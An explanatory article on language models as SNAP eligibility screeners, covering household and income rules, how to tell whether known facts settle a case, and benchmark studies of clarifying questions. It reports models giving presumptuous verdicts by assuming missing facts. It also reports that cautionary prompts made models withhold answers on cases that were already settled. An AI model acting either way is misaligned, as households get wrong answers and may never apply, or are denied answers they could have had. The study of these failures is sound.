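# Language models as benefits-eligibility screeners: missing household facts, clarifying questions and guesses

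## What a benefits screener does and which household facts it needs

A benefits screener is a tool or a person that tells a household whether it probably qualifies for a public benefit such as food assistance, health cover, a tax credit or unemployment pay. Only the agency that runs the program can make the official decision, called the determination. Many people now ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether they qualify, and they rarely supply every fact the rules depend on. The model can answer anyway, ask for more information, or hold off on answering. The choice matters because a household that is told it doesn't qualify may never apply.

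The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance program, shows how many facts such a question can involve. The federal government pays for most of SNAP, and the states run it. SNAP reached an average of 42.4 million people a month in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service primer *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026). By November 2026 the number had fallen to about 36 million.

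To get a SNAP determination, a household applies to its state agency, goes through an interview and sends proof of what it reported. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program, the agency usually sends its decision within 30 days, and a household that disagrees has 90 days to request a hearing. Screening involves none of these steps, and developers tend to be careful to distinguish it from a determination. USDA (2015) described the web form it launched in 2003 as only an estimator, whose users still had to contact their local agency. Mississippi's online form, *SNAP/TANF Services*, archived in 2016, carried a notice that a household with a negative result could still apply for an official decision.

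Screeners include web forms, navigators and chatbots. Navigators help people apply but work outside the benefits agency, and some use a ring binder such as *Our SNAP Eligibility Prescreening Guide*. People call both navigators and the agency's own eligibility workers "caseworkers", but only the eligibility workers decide cases. Some agencies now have chatbots on their websites. For example, an Ohio county's benefits office offers a "virtual assistant" beside its page on *SNAP Work Requirement Changes*. General chatbots can also act as screeners, though they weren't built for it.

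Ordinary software calculates benefits well when it has complete facts. SNAP Screener's *How Accurate is This Website?* reports that the site's calculator came within $2 of the official benefit in 98.64% of 37,000 real cases. Those cases came from federal records of households already on SNAP, whose facts a caseworker had collected. The result does not show how accurate the site is for people who fill in the form alone or for households that do not qualify. The site's owners warn visitors that applying is the only way to find out whether they qualify.

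### The SNAP rules and the facts behind them

A household, for any benefit, is the set of people whose facts the program counts together. For SNAP, that generally means people who live together and also buy food and prepare meals together, so roommates who shop and cook separately may apply separately. Spouses who live together must apply together even if they buy and cook food separately. The same rule covers parents living with their children aged 21 or younger and, with some exceptions, a caretaker living with a minor under that person's parental control. A person aged 60 or over who cannot cook separately because of a disability may sometimes apply apart from the others in the home, if the others' income is low. Medicaid, the public health coverage for people on low incomes, uses the tax-filing household instead, so one family can have different household sizes for SNAP and Medicaid in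 the same application.

Most households must then pass two income tests. Gross income, which is all income the rules do not exclude, before deductions, may not exceed 130% of the federal poverty level. Net income, which is what remains after deductions, may not exceed 100% of that level. The current figures come from USDA's August 21 memorandum, *SNAP* (2026), and apply from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027 in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC.

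| Household size | Gross monthly limit | Net monthly limit | Standard deduction | Maximum monthly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,729 | $1,330 | $217 | $306 |
| 2 | $2,345 | $1,804 | $217 | $562 |
| 3 | $2,960 | $2,277 | $217 | $808 |
| 4 | $3,575 | $2,750 | $229 | $1,023 |

To calculate net income, a caseworker starts with gross income and subtracts 20% of earnings, the standard deduction, the cost of child or dependent care that the household needs for work or training, and legally required child support payments. Finally, if rent and utilities exceed half of the remaining income, the caseworker subtracts the excess, up to $769. A household with a member who is 60 or older or has a disability is exempt from the gross income test, has no cap on its housing deduction, and can deduct that member's medical costs above $35 a month. The benefit is the maximum benefit for the household's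 size minus 30% of its net income.

The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a worker who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours a week, or $1,732 a month. If the worker lives alone, that is $3 over the 130% gross income limit. The worker's net income after the earnings and standard deductions is at most $1,168.60, well below the net limit, but the worker has to pass both tests and so is ineligible. With a child in the household, the same worker would pass. The gross test also doesn't apply if the worker is 60 or older or has a disability.

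The state a household lives in can also affect whether it qualifies for SNAP. Under an option called broad-based categorical eligibility, states can raise the gross income limit to as much as 200% of the poverty level and drop the limit on savings, which is otherwise $3,000, or $4,750 for a household with an older or disabled member. As of June 2026, 43 states, the District of Columbia, Guam and the US Virgin Islands used the option. Of these, 29 had raised the income limit to 200% and eight had kept it at 130%. In November 2026 USDA proposed to restrict the option and estimated that about 6.3 million people would lose SNAP as a result (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Admin Rule Change Could Cut 6.3 Million From Food Aid Program*). If USDA adopts the rule, it would take effect in 2029.

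Eligibility depends on student and immigration status as well as money. Students aged 18 to 49 who attend college at least half-time are mostly ineligible, but exceptions include those who work 20 hours a week and some parents of young children. USDA told state agencies that a July 2025 law narrowed eligibility to US citizens and nationals, lawful permanent residents, Cuban and Haitian entrants, and citizens of the Pacific island nations in the Compact of Free Association. Adult permanent residents must generally have been in the country for five years.

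The same law tightened the work rules. According to USDA's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025), adults aged 18 to 64 who can work and have no child under 14 in the household may receive SNAP for only three months in any 36, unless they work or attend a work program for about 20 hours a week. Pregnant people and some others are still exempt.

### How facts go missing

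An applicant who types two sentences into a chatbot has left out most of the household facts a screener needs, and often has no way of knowing that they matter. People may not realize that child support they receive is income they have to report, according to *Getting Clear Answers about Income and Household Composition*, a guide for agencies from the nonprofit Code for America. A permanent resident might not think to mention the relative who signed an affidavit of support years ago. Unless an exemption applies, caseworkers have to add that sponsor's income and savings to the applicant's own, so USDA tells them to find out at the interview whether there is a sponsor.

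Sometimes an applicant understands the question but does not know the answer. Someone with two part-time jobs, irregular shifts and no pay stubs cannot easily give a monthly income. Code for America advises agencies to ask for the hourly wage, hours and pay frequency, and then calculate the monthly income themselves. If the $10-an-hour worker multiplied a $400 week by four, they would report $1,600 and appear to pass the one-person test, but the correct monthly figure, $1,732, fails it.

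Ambiguous answers are harder to spot than missing ones because they look complete. "There are four of us" could mean four people who live together or four who eat together. A parent with part-time custody might, in good faith, either count a child or leave the child out.

Some people know the answer but withhold it. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had dealt with SNAP and had been rejected at least once. They found that stigma kept applicants from fully disclosing their finances, and that hostile caseworkers made this worse. Some participants expected to speak more freely to an AI system, but the group was very small and recruited on an internet forum, and the interviews did not measure whether anyone disclosed more.

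None of this should be confused with a rule that the model does not know. Take an unemployed veteran of 58 with no children and no health problems, who has told the chatbot all of it. USDA's public page on work requirements, with an update date of July 16, 2026, still listed the old age range of 18 to 54 and the old exemption for veterans, under a banner about pending changes. A model that relied on the page would tell the veteran that the three-month limit does not apply. Under the 2025 law it does. No question to the veteran could repair that mistake, and a web search might lead straight back to the outdated page. (Even the Congressional Research Service's primer gives the upper age as 65, where USDA's memorandum has 64.)

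Vals AI, a company that tests models, tried to separate the problem of missing rules from that of missing household facts in its *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). SNAP experts checked the grading criteria for 459 scenarios, and models answered with or without web search and with or without the chance to ask follow-up questions. The average score was 28.2% with neither, 32.7% with search alone, 52.7% with follow-up questions alone and 58.4% with both. Roughly, search supplies missing rules and follow-up questions supply missing facts, so missing facts look like the larger problem. I would not rely on the exact ratio, though, because many scenarios concern lost cards, renewals or overpayments, and a longer conversation may also give a model more chances to mention what the graders wanted.

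Scores have risen since that June study. By October 12, 2026, the best model on Vals AI's ranking, Claude Opus 5, reached 76.93% with both aids.

### Four possible responses

Suppose Rosa, who earns the same $1,732 a month, asks a chatbot whether she can get SNAP and adds that she lives with her brother. She is 35, a citizen, not a student and not disabled, and her state has kept the 130% limit. She doesn't say whether they buy and cook their food together. If they don't, she counts as a household of one, and her income is $3 over the limit. If they do, they count as a household of two, the limit is $2,345, and they pass the income tests if her brother's income is $613 or less.

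The model can decide, which means giving a verdict because the known facts settle the case. If Rosa earned $700 and her brother earned nothing, the known facts would settle the income tests, because she would pass whether or not they shared meals. Such a case is determinable, meaning that no possible value of the missing facts would change the verdict. Rosa's case is not determinable when she earns $1,732 and her brother's income is unknown.

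The model might ask a clarifying question, here whether Rosa and her brother buy and prepare food together, and then perhaps another about his income. It might make a best guess, answering yes or no even though the case is not determinable. Or it might defer, withholding a verdict and naming the facts it still needs. A guess can be honest if the model labels it as one. A model that flatly tells Rosa she earns too much, without establishing that she cooks alone, shows what researchers call presumptuousness, which means giving a definite verdict that the facts do not support.

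### Counting the errors

If Rosa's brother has no income and they share their meals, that "no" is a wrongful exclusion, or false negative, because the household is eligible. She and her brother would miss out on about $211 a month, before any housing deduction. If they cook separately and the model's answer is "yes", the error is a wrongful inclusion, or false positive, and Rosa spends time on an application that the agency rejects. The same terms apply when an agency denies an eligible household or approves an ineligible one.

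Researchers summarize such errors over many cases with three numbers. For example, a screener might assess ten households, six of them eligible. If it calls five households eligible and is right about four, it has missed two eligible households and wrongly encouraged one ineligible household.

- Recall is the share of eligible cases that the screener found: 4 of 6, or 67%.
- Precision is the share of its "eligible" verdicts that were right: 4 of 5, or 80%.
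- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 73%.

F1 is convenient for ranking models but can mislead. A screener that told all ten households they were eligible would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 60% and an F1 of 75%, slightly higher than the F1 of the screener that classed some as eligible and others as ineligible.

Recall also depends on how deferrals are counted. Suppose the first screener had given no verdict on the two eligible households it missed, instead of rejecting them. Its recall would still be 67% if these deferrals counted as misses, but 100% if they were left out of the calculation.

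## Judging whether the known facts already settle eligibility

Before asking a clarifying question, a model has to judge whether the known facts already settle eligibility. A missing fact matters only if it could change the decision. Whether Rosa and her brother shared meals was unknown both when she earned $700 and when she earned $1,732, but it mattered only in the second case. A model therefore can't make this judgment by counting missing facts.

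### Checking every possible answer

The test for whether a case is determinable has three steps.

1. List every combination of values that the missing facts could take, given what the household has already said. Each combination is a completion of the case.
2. Apply the eligibility rule to each completion.
3. If every completion leads to the same verdict, stop and give it. If any two disagree, the case is not determinable.

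Let k be the known facts, U(k) the set of completions (ways to fill in the missing facts) that fit them, and V(k, u) the verdict for a completion u. The case is determinable if V(k, u) is the same for every u in U(k), regardless of how likely each completion is. If 99 of 100 completions make a household eligible and one does not, the case is not determinable, and a "yes" is still a best guess, though probably a good one.

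Ten missing yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible completions, and an unknown income has far too many possible values to list. But when a rule compares a total with a threshold, checking the lowest and highest possible totals is enough. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *When to Stop Asking* for medical scores, which add up points for a patient's symptoms and history. Let S_min and S_max be the patient's lowest and highest possible totals, and θ the threshold. The case is determinable if S_min ≥ θ or S_max < θ, and undeterminable if S_min < θ ≤ S_max.

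SNAP's gross income test works in the opposite direction, because a high total counts against the household. A total exactly at the limit passes, so a household certainly passes if S_max is at or below the limit and certainly fails if S_min is above it. Suppose a mother of two earns $2,400 a month and also receives an unstated amount of child support. The limit for three people is $2,960. If the support could be anything up to $400, her highest possible total is $2,800 and she passes. If it could be as much as $700, her total is between $2,400 and $3,100, and she could pass or fail. Unlike a medical score, child support has no fixed maximum, so the screener needs an upper bound from her. It does not need the exact amount, since she passes with any amount up to $560.

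### Requirements, alternatives and exceptions

Most eligibility rules combine several conditions. The SNAP income rule is in the eCFR's *§ 273.9 Income and deductions* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of federal regulations). Besides the two income tests and the exemption for older or disabled members, it lets a categorically eligible household skip both tests. As one condition, that is:

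*categorically eligible* OR (*passes the net test* AND (*passes the gross test* OR *has an older or disabled member*))

A screener can answer "no" once a household fails either of two requirements joined by "and", and "yes" once it meets either of two alternatives joined by "or". The worker who lives alone on $1,732 a month fails the gross income test, but the screener must still rule out the exceptions for age, disability and categorical eligibility before answering "no".

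A "yes" is usually harder to establish than a "no", because every requirement must hold. For example, SNAP excludes households with a member on strike, unless they were eligible the day before the strike began. It also excludes people whom an agency has disqualified for deliberately breaking the program's rules. Few applicants would think to mention that neither exclusion applies to them. Under a strict reading of the definition, a screener could therefore say "yes" only after a very long interview. A usable screener has to assume some facts, and whether a case is determinable depends on those assumptions. It would be sensible for the screener to state them with its verdict.

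### A mother, two children and a brother who may share their food

A mother lives with her two young children and her adult brother, and asks whether she and the children can get SNAP. The eCFR's *Part 273—Certification of Eligible Households* does not include adult siblings among the relatives an agency must always count together, so whether the brother counts depends on whether he shares food with the family. If he were her 20-year-old son instead, he would count either way, and the screener would not need to ask about food.

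For simplicity, the example assumes that the state uses the 130% gross income limit, all four people are citizens who meet the work rules, nobody is disabled or 60 or older, and the household's savings are below the limit. It also assumes that the brother does not pay his sister for meals and that all the income is wages.

Because all the income is wages, any household here that passes the gross test also passes the net test. A household of three exactly at the gross limit has a net income of at most $2,960 × 0.8 − $217 = $2,151, and the net limit is $2,277. For a household of four, the maximum is $3,575 × 0.8 − $229 = $2,631, and the limit is $2,750. The screener therefore needs to compute only the gross test, once for each possible household.

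| Mother's monthly wages | Brother's monthly wages | Separate food: three people, limit $2,960 | Shared food: four people, limit $3,575 | Does the screener need to ask about food? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $900 | $2,400, passes | $3,300, passes | No |
| $2,400 | $1,500 | $2,400, passes | $3,900, fails | Yes |
| $3,100 | $300 | $3,100, fails | $3,400, passes | Yes |
| $3,100 | $800 | $3,100, fails | $3,900, fails | No |

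If the mother earns $2,400, sharing food with her brother changes the result only if he earns more than $1,175, in which case it makes the family ineligible. If she earns $3,100 and he earns $300, sharing food makes them eligible, because adding a fourth person raises the income limit by more than his wages. A model therefore can't avoid errors by always assuming the larger household or always assuming the smaller one.

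A model that works out the range of incomes and the range of limits separately can mistake the first row for an open case, because the highest possible income ($3,300) is above the lowest possible limit ($2,960). No way of filling in the missing facts produces both numbers, since the brother's wages count only if the four-person limit applies. The screener has to work out the income and the limit together for each possible answer, then compare them.

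The facts in the first row also settle only eligibility, not the benefit amount. Before any housing deduction, the four would get about $300 a month as one household. As two households, the mother and children would get about $297 and the brother about $155. To estimate the benefit, a screener would still have to ask whether they are one household or two.

Without the simplifications, the question about shared food can become unnecessary or more complicated. USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026), a chart of state limits as of June, lists Georgia and Ohio at 130% of the poverty level, Texas at 165% and California at 200%. At 165%, the limits are $3,757 for three people and $4,538 for four, so all four families in the table would pass the income test in Texas whether or not they shared food. It would therefore make sense for a screener to find out the state first. The federal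 proposal to restrict these higher limits could make the food question decisive for many more families from 2029, but it was still a proposal on December 2, according to NPR (2026).

The brother might also pay his sister for his meals. If she provides more than two meals a day and he pays at least $306 a month, the maximum benefit for one person, he counts as a boarder. He then can't apply on his own, and his sister can choose whether to include him. His payments, less her costs, count as her income. If she earns $2,400, he earns $1,500 and he pays her $306, she can leave him out, which makes her income at most $2,706, and she passes. A screener that asked only whether they eat together or separately would miss this arrangement, so a model can check every completion it knows of and still be wrong.

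### Experiments with medical scores

The most direct evidence on how well language models make this judgment comes from medicine. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, February 2026) gave eight models descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient met the threshold of a named medical score. The models could answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". Each model was tested only on scores it had explained correctly, so that ignorance of the rules would not account for the errors.

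With complete information, every model was right at least 93% of the time. When facts were missing but the known ones already settled the result, accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%. When the missing facts could change the result, accuracy fell to between 11% (GPT-5.2) and 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) under the plainest prompt. The models thus judged too early much more often than they needlessly declined to judge.

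The researchers also classified 125 wrong answers from models told to think step by step. In 102 of them (81.6%), the model had filled in a plausible value for a missing item and carried on. Often it assumed that the patient did not have a condition because the description did not mention it. In benefits screening, the equivalent would be to assume that a brother eats separately because the description does not mention him sharing meals.

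Telling the models to be careful reduced one kind of error but increased another. A prompt that stressed the consequences of mistakes raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 64% to 86% on cases where the known facts did not settle eligibility, but lowered it from 81% to 62% on cases where they did despite the gaps. The model became more reluctant to answer in general without getting better at recognizing when it had enough information.

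In the February test, the researchers made the incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, so cases with fewer known facts tended to be the ones where eligibility couldn't be determined. A model could have scored fairly well just by counting the known facts.

#### Adding one more relevant fact

The October study, *When to Stop Asking*, distinguished how many facts are known from whether they settle the answer. One of the scores it used, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

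Two patient descriptions can each give three of the five facts in a score, yet only one may be determinable. An 80-year-old with heart failure and no diabetes already has the two points needed, and the missing facts can't lower the total, so the case is determinable. Another patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and the description leaves out age and any previous stroke. The total could be anywhere from one to four, so the case is undeterminable.

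The models saw such cases in pairs and had to pick the one with enough information for a verdict, so guessing would be right half the time. The prompt named the score but did not list its rules or explain how to judge. Watanabe and colleagues wrote 120 original pairs, eight for each of 15 medical scores, and made eight altered versions of each, for 1,080 pairs in all. In two versions, they added one more relevant fact to either the determinable or the undeterminable case. In the other six, they added irrelevant text of three lengths to one case or the other. None of the additions changed which case was determinable.

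In the example, the researchers added that the second patient was 68. That rules out the point for age, but a previous stroke could still raise the total from one to three, so the case stays undeterminable.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got wrong, without reasoning and at the highest reasoning setting tested. The irrelevant text here is one sentence, about as long as the added fact.

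| Model | Reasoning | Original pairs | Relevant fact added to determinable case | Relevant fact added to undeterminable case | Irrelevant text added to determinable case | Irrelevant text added to undeterminable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 34.2 | 23.3 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 42.5 | 35.8 | 52.5 | 55.8 | 39.2 |
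| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 12.5 | 4.2 | 23.3 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 34.2 | 22.5 | 49.2 | 54.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0 | 5.0 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off | 37.5 | 35.0 | 43.3 | 61.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 16.7 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Off | 37.5 | 36.7 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | On | 20.0 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 23.3 | 19.2 |

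Reasoning cut the error rate on the original pairs from 34–43% to 2–20%. But in every row, adding one more relevant fact to the undeterminable case led to more errors. The researchers call this "factor coverage bias", the tendency to treat the amount of relevant information as a sign that there is enough of it.

The measure of bias was the error rate when the fact went to the undeterminable case minus the error rate when it went to the determinable one. Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but not less biased, with a difference of 16.7 percentage points without reasoning and 19.2 with it. For GPT-5.5, reasoning reduced the difference from 29.2 points to 3.3. But with reasoning, GPT-5.5 made only six errors in 120 when the fact went to the undeterminable case and two when it went to the determinable one, which is too few to show whether the bias was gone.

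Longer descriptions do not explain the result. Without reasoning, irrelevant text made a case look less settled rather than more. Qwen3.5-27B got 78% of pairs wrong when padding made the determinable case about four times as long, and 10% when the padding was in the undeterminable case instead. With reasoning switched on, the rates were 21% and 20%.

It is less clear that the models were responding to the number of facts, because learning that the patient is 68 also narrows the possible total from between one and four to between one and three. A model that treated a nearly settled case as settled would make the same mistake. The prompt left out the scoring rules, so some of the errors may also come from misremembering them, but that would not explain why the errors moved so consistently in one direction.

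The exact rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would give a premature verdict in practice. A chatbot sees one case at a time and isn't told that the case is one of a pair with exactly one right answer. The cases were short and artificial, made from fixed phrases that a single doctor had checked. Newer models have replaced both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### What carries over to benefits

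An income limit is a threshold, so software can work out whether the known facts settle a SNAP household's case exactly as it can for a patient's. Models also seem likely to fill gaps with plausible values in both fields, since the February study found them doing so with rules they could explain.

Models also reach verdicts too early outside medicine. *LexPilot* (2026) tested three models on questions from people seeking advice about civil cases in China, with essential details missing. The models pointed out the gaps in only 4.2% to 7.3% of answers and went straight to predicting the verdict in 34.4% to 41.3%. Models also stopped asking questions too early in BeNYfits, a benchmark of benefits interviews.

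Factor coverage bias would be a particular problem for thorough applicants. Suppose the mother volunteers her wages, her brother's wages, her rent, her heating bill, the children's ages and what she pays for child care. These facts are all relevant to SNAP, but they don't show whether her brother shares the food. If the bias carries over to benefits screening, she is more likely to get a premature verdict than someone who typed two lines.

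The closest evidence from benefits cases is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on unemployment insurance cases. GPT 5.2 correctly withheld a verdict in 70% of cases with four facts missing, while two other systems did so in only 7% of cases with one fact missing. But four missing facts are easier to notice than one, even for an unbiased model. The paper also tested having the system check the facts against a list of requirements before it decided.

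Benefits screening differs from the October study in several ways. The CHADS₂ threshold is always two, whereas the SNAP limit can depend on the missing fact, as it does with the brother. Applicants also reveal facts over several messages, and the study did not test whether the bias grows as a conversation goes on. Finally, a needless question about groceries does less harm than a needless medical test, which can injure a patient. The question takes only a few seconds, so a benefits screener can ask somewhat more than necessary, as long as applicants don't give up.

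The mother's family would make a good test case. With her wages at $2,400, the known facts settle the gross income test if her brother earns $900 but not if he earns $1,500, even though the same fact is missing in both cases. A researcher could add the family's rent, which can't settle that test, to the $1,500 case and see whether models become more likely to give a verdict.

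## Asking clarifying questions one at a time

Once a model has identified a case as not determinable, it has to find the missing fact, which usually only the applicant knows. *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading* (Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues, 2018) introduced ShARC, an early test of this skill. The dataset has 32,436 test items built from 948 short passages of rules on subjects such as benefit programs, grants and traffic law. Each item contains a passage, a user's question, sometimes a description of the user's situation, and any follow-up questions and answers so far. The system must answer yes or no, mark the passage as irrelevant, or ask a follow-up question.

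In one item, a person working for an employer in Canada asks whether to keep paying National Insurance, the UK's social security contribution. The rule requires payment only for the first 52 weeks abroad, so the system should ask whether the person has been abroad for longer than 52 weeks. In a sample of 100 questions, about 41% involved rules where meeting any one of several conditions is enough, and 27% involved rules where all the conditions must be met. In 13%, the layout and wording didn't make it easy to tell which kind of rule it was.

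The best complete system of 2018 chose the right kind of response 62% of the time. Saeidi and colleagues also tested how much good questions help people. Participants who only answered an assistant's questions reached the right conclusion 93% of the time, compared with 68% for those who read the rule themselves, and were more than twice as fast. The assistant was idealized rather than one of the trained systems, so the result reflects the value of correct questions.

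Zhong and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *E3*, improved on the early systems by extracting the conditions from a passage and tracking which ones the conversation had already answered. The unanswered conditions were candidates for the next question. ShARC's answer key has small flaws. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found five records, in two groups, where identical inputs had different required responses. In one group, the required response was "no" for one record and a follow-up question for another. They found no such conflict among the 8,276 test records, so the effect on published scores is probably slight.

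A bigger limitation for benefits screening is that every follow-up question in ShARC is a yes-or-no question about one short passage. A benefits screener has to ask about several household members, amounts of money, and often more than one program.

### BeNYfits

*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeNYfits, a test closer to a real benefits interview. It covers 82 New York City programs, including tax credits, housing, child care and job training, with rules taken from the city's plain-English summaries. Some rules are simple, such as those for the ID card, which any resident aged 10 or over can get, while an air conditioner subsidy has ten separate requirements.

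The researchers generated households of up to six people by computer and wrote a profile of each. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, used the profile to play the applicant as a simulated user. A household counts as eligible for a benefits program if any member is eligible. The researchers wrote a checker program by hand for each of the 82 sets of rules to determine the right answers. The checker is given every fact about the household, while the model under test has to ask for them.

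The researchers built two sets of households. For the Diverse set, they started with 10,000 random households and kept 56 that together cover every distinct reason for passing or failing found in the full group. These form 305 household-program pairs, 48% of which are eligible. The Representative set has 25 households, drawn from statistics in 78 sources, and each household asks about an average of 9.8 programs. Only about 15% of its pairs are eligible. This set is less representative than its name suggests, because the researchers drew each characteristic separately and so didn't reproduce real links between, say, age and income.

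The conversation runs in a loop.

1. The model reads the rules and asks a clarifying question. Its instructions include "Only ask about one fact at a time."
2. After the answer, a second prompt asks whether the information is now sufficient to determine eligibility for all the programs.
3. If the model replies "false", it asks another question. If it replies "true", it predicts a yes or no for each program, guessing where eligibility is still unclear.

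The researchers capped conversations at an average of 20 questions per program and 100 in total. The readiness check in step 2 is strict, because the model should still answer "false" when nine programs are settled and one is open. The check is also easy to get wrong, because a directly prompted model has to reply in one word without first working through the rules.

The simulated applicant is easier to interview than most people because it has a complete description of its household and no reason to hide anything. When the researchers checked 61 of its answers, 60 matched the profile, and five included information the question hadn't asked for.

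### Choosing the next question

A model can use a simple rule to choose its next question: count how many programs each missing fact affects. Age matters for 53 of the 82 BeNYfits programs, while the average fact matters for about three, so asking for everyone's age early can help the model make progress on many programs at once. The count should include only programs that the household is asking about and that are still undecided, or the model will keep asking about facts that no longer matter.

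A more exact method is to calculate how much each question would reduce the uncertainty about the verdict. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits. For N equally likely possibilities, it is log₂ N, the formula that *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) uses to score guessing games. Eight such possibilities have an entropy of three bits, and a yes-or-no question that halves them reduces the entropy by one bit. For a verdict with probability p of being "no", the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

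The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use this quantity to pick questions for language models. Applied to a verdict V, a question x and its possible answers y, it is:

EIG(x) = H(V) − Σ P(y) × H(V | y)

The mother of two from the earlier example earns $2,400 a month and lives with her brother. Under the simplified SNAP rules, the family fails the income test only if they share food with him and he earns more than $1,175. If sharing and not sharing are equally likely, and his wages are equally likely to be $600, $900, $1,100 or $1,500 whether or not they share, then one of the eight possible completions is ineligible and the entropy of the verdict is 0.54 bits.

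| Question | Chance that the answer settles the case | Average entropy afterwards | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you and your brother buy and prepare food together? | 50% | 0.41 bits | 0.14 bits |
| How much does your brother earn? | 75% | 0.25 bits | 0.29 bits |
| How much is your rent? | 0% | 0.54 bits | 0 bits |

The model should ask about the brother's wages first. Three of the four amounts settle the case, so it needs to ask about food only if the answer is $1,500. Rent matters for SNAP in general but doesn't affect this verdict.

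The probabilities here are invented, and a real screener would need a source for them. Choudhury and colleagues had the language model propose possible answers to the overall problem, then discarded any that conflicted with the conversation so far. They needed this filter because even GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, regularly proposed answers that earlier replies had ruled out. In the game of 20 Questions, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask questions. A benefits screener could get rough probabilities from household survey data.

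Information gain is better for ranking questions than for deciding when to stop asking them. If there is a 1% chance that the family is ineligible, the remaining entropy is only 0.08 bits, so no question can have a high information gain, but the known facts still don't settle whether the family is eligible.

#### Clear, general and in the right order

Even a relevant question yields little information if the answer would be unreliable. In a *BED-LLM* example about guessing a famous person, asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains 0.01 bits, because either answer would be about equally likely even if the model knew who the person was. "Is your brother part of your household?" has a similar weakness. The mother may take it to mean living together, so her "yes" would reveal little about whether they buy and prepare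 food together. Asking that directly is more useful.

Questions can also be too specific. Models in BeNYfits asked "Is your total annual income below $69,900?" when the actual income would have helped with other programs too. For the mother's SNAP case, asking "Does your brother earn more than $1,175 a month?" is as useful as asking what he earns. But if she also wants to know about a tax credit with a different limit, the model has to ask again.

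Someone with irregular shifts may be unable to state their monthly income but quite sure that it is below $1,175. A model could reasonably ask for the amount first and, if the applicant doesn't know, ask whether it is below the threshold.

The order of questions also matters, because some make sense only after others. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical decision trees, in which one finding determines which examination comes next. Models reached the right conclusion more often when they asked in the right order, even among conversations that had gathered every necessary fact. In benefits screening, the equivalent would be asking who lives in the home before asking about anyone's age, school or wages.

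### One question or several together

The main argument for asking one question at a time is that each answer can make the next question unnecessary. In the mother's case, a model that starts with wages asks 1.25 questions on average, whereas a batch would always contain both questions. But the model sends 1.25 messages on average instead of the batch's one. If a household has to supply ten facts whatever it answers, asking one at a time takes ten exchanges instead of one and saves no questions.

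Huang and colleagues used puzzles with missing values to test whether AI systems do better when they spread their questions over several turns. In logic problems and models of gene regulation, systems that did so often gathered more of what they needed with the same total number of questions. In mathematics problems, models limited to one question per turn often gathered less because they stopped too early and guessed. An instruction like the one in BeNYfits could therefore contribute to premature verdicts if a model treats one answer as enough.

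Neither result accounts for the effort of answering questions, since a computer supplied the answers in these tasks. BeNYfits does penalize long conversations, by dividing the F1 score by 1 + T/100, where T is the number of questions. The penalty is mild, since going from 10 questions to 30 lowers the final score by about 15% if F1 stays the same. It is also the same for a question about a year's income as for a yes-or-no question about having children.

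Toles and colleagues recruited 58 people on a New York university campus, had each choose five benefits programs, and assigned them to one of two chatbots. Those who used GPT-4o rated their irritation at 2.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.50 for those who used ProADA, a system that uses code to work out its questions. Both chatbots ask about one fact at a time, so the difference suggests that people mind poor questions more than the format. It can't show whether they would have preferred to get several questions at once. The participants were also students who had agreed to a paid session of about five minutes per chatbot, and their situation was very different from that of a parent applying for food assistance on a phone.

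#### Impatient and confused applicants

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied more difficult users, though only simulated ones. The models had to find a suitable service among 3,971 in Indiana by asking about needs, location, schedule, documents and eligibility, then searching a database. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7-Max, each held 240 conversations of at most eight turns. The table gives averages over the seven models.

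| Simulated user | Turns | All search requirements correct | Right service chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 5.8 | 55% | 75% |
| Impatient | 4.9 | 42% | 73% |
| Rambling | 6.0 | 30% | 58% |
| Self-contradictory | 7.1 | 9% | 26% |

When users were impatient, the models had shorter conversations and got the complete set of requirements right less often, but they still found the right service almost as often. A search with a missing requirement may still return the right food pantry. Omissions matter more in an eligibility verdict, because the missing requirement may be the one that decides the case.

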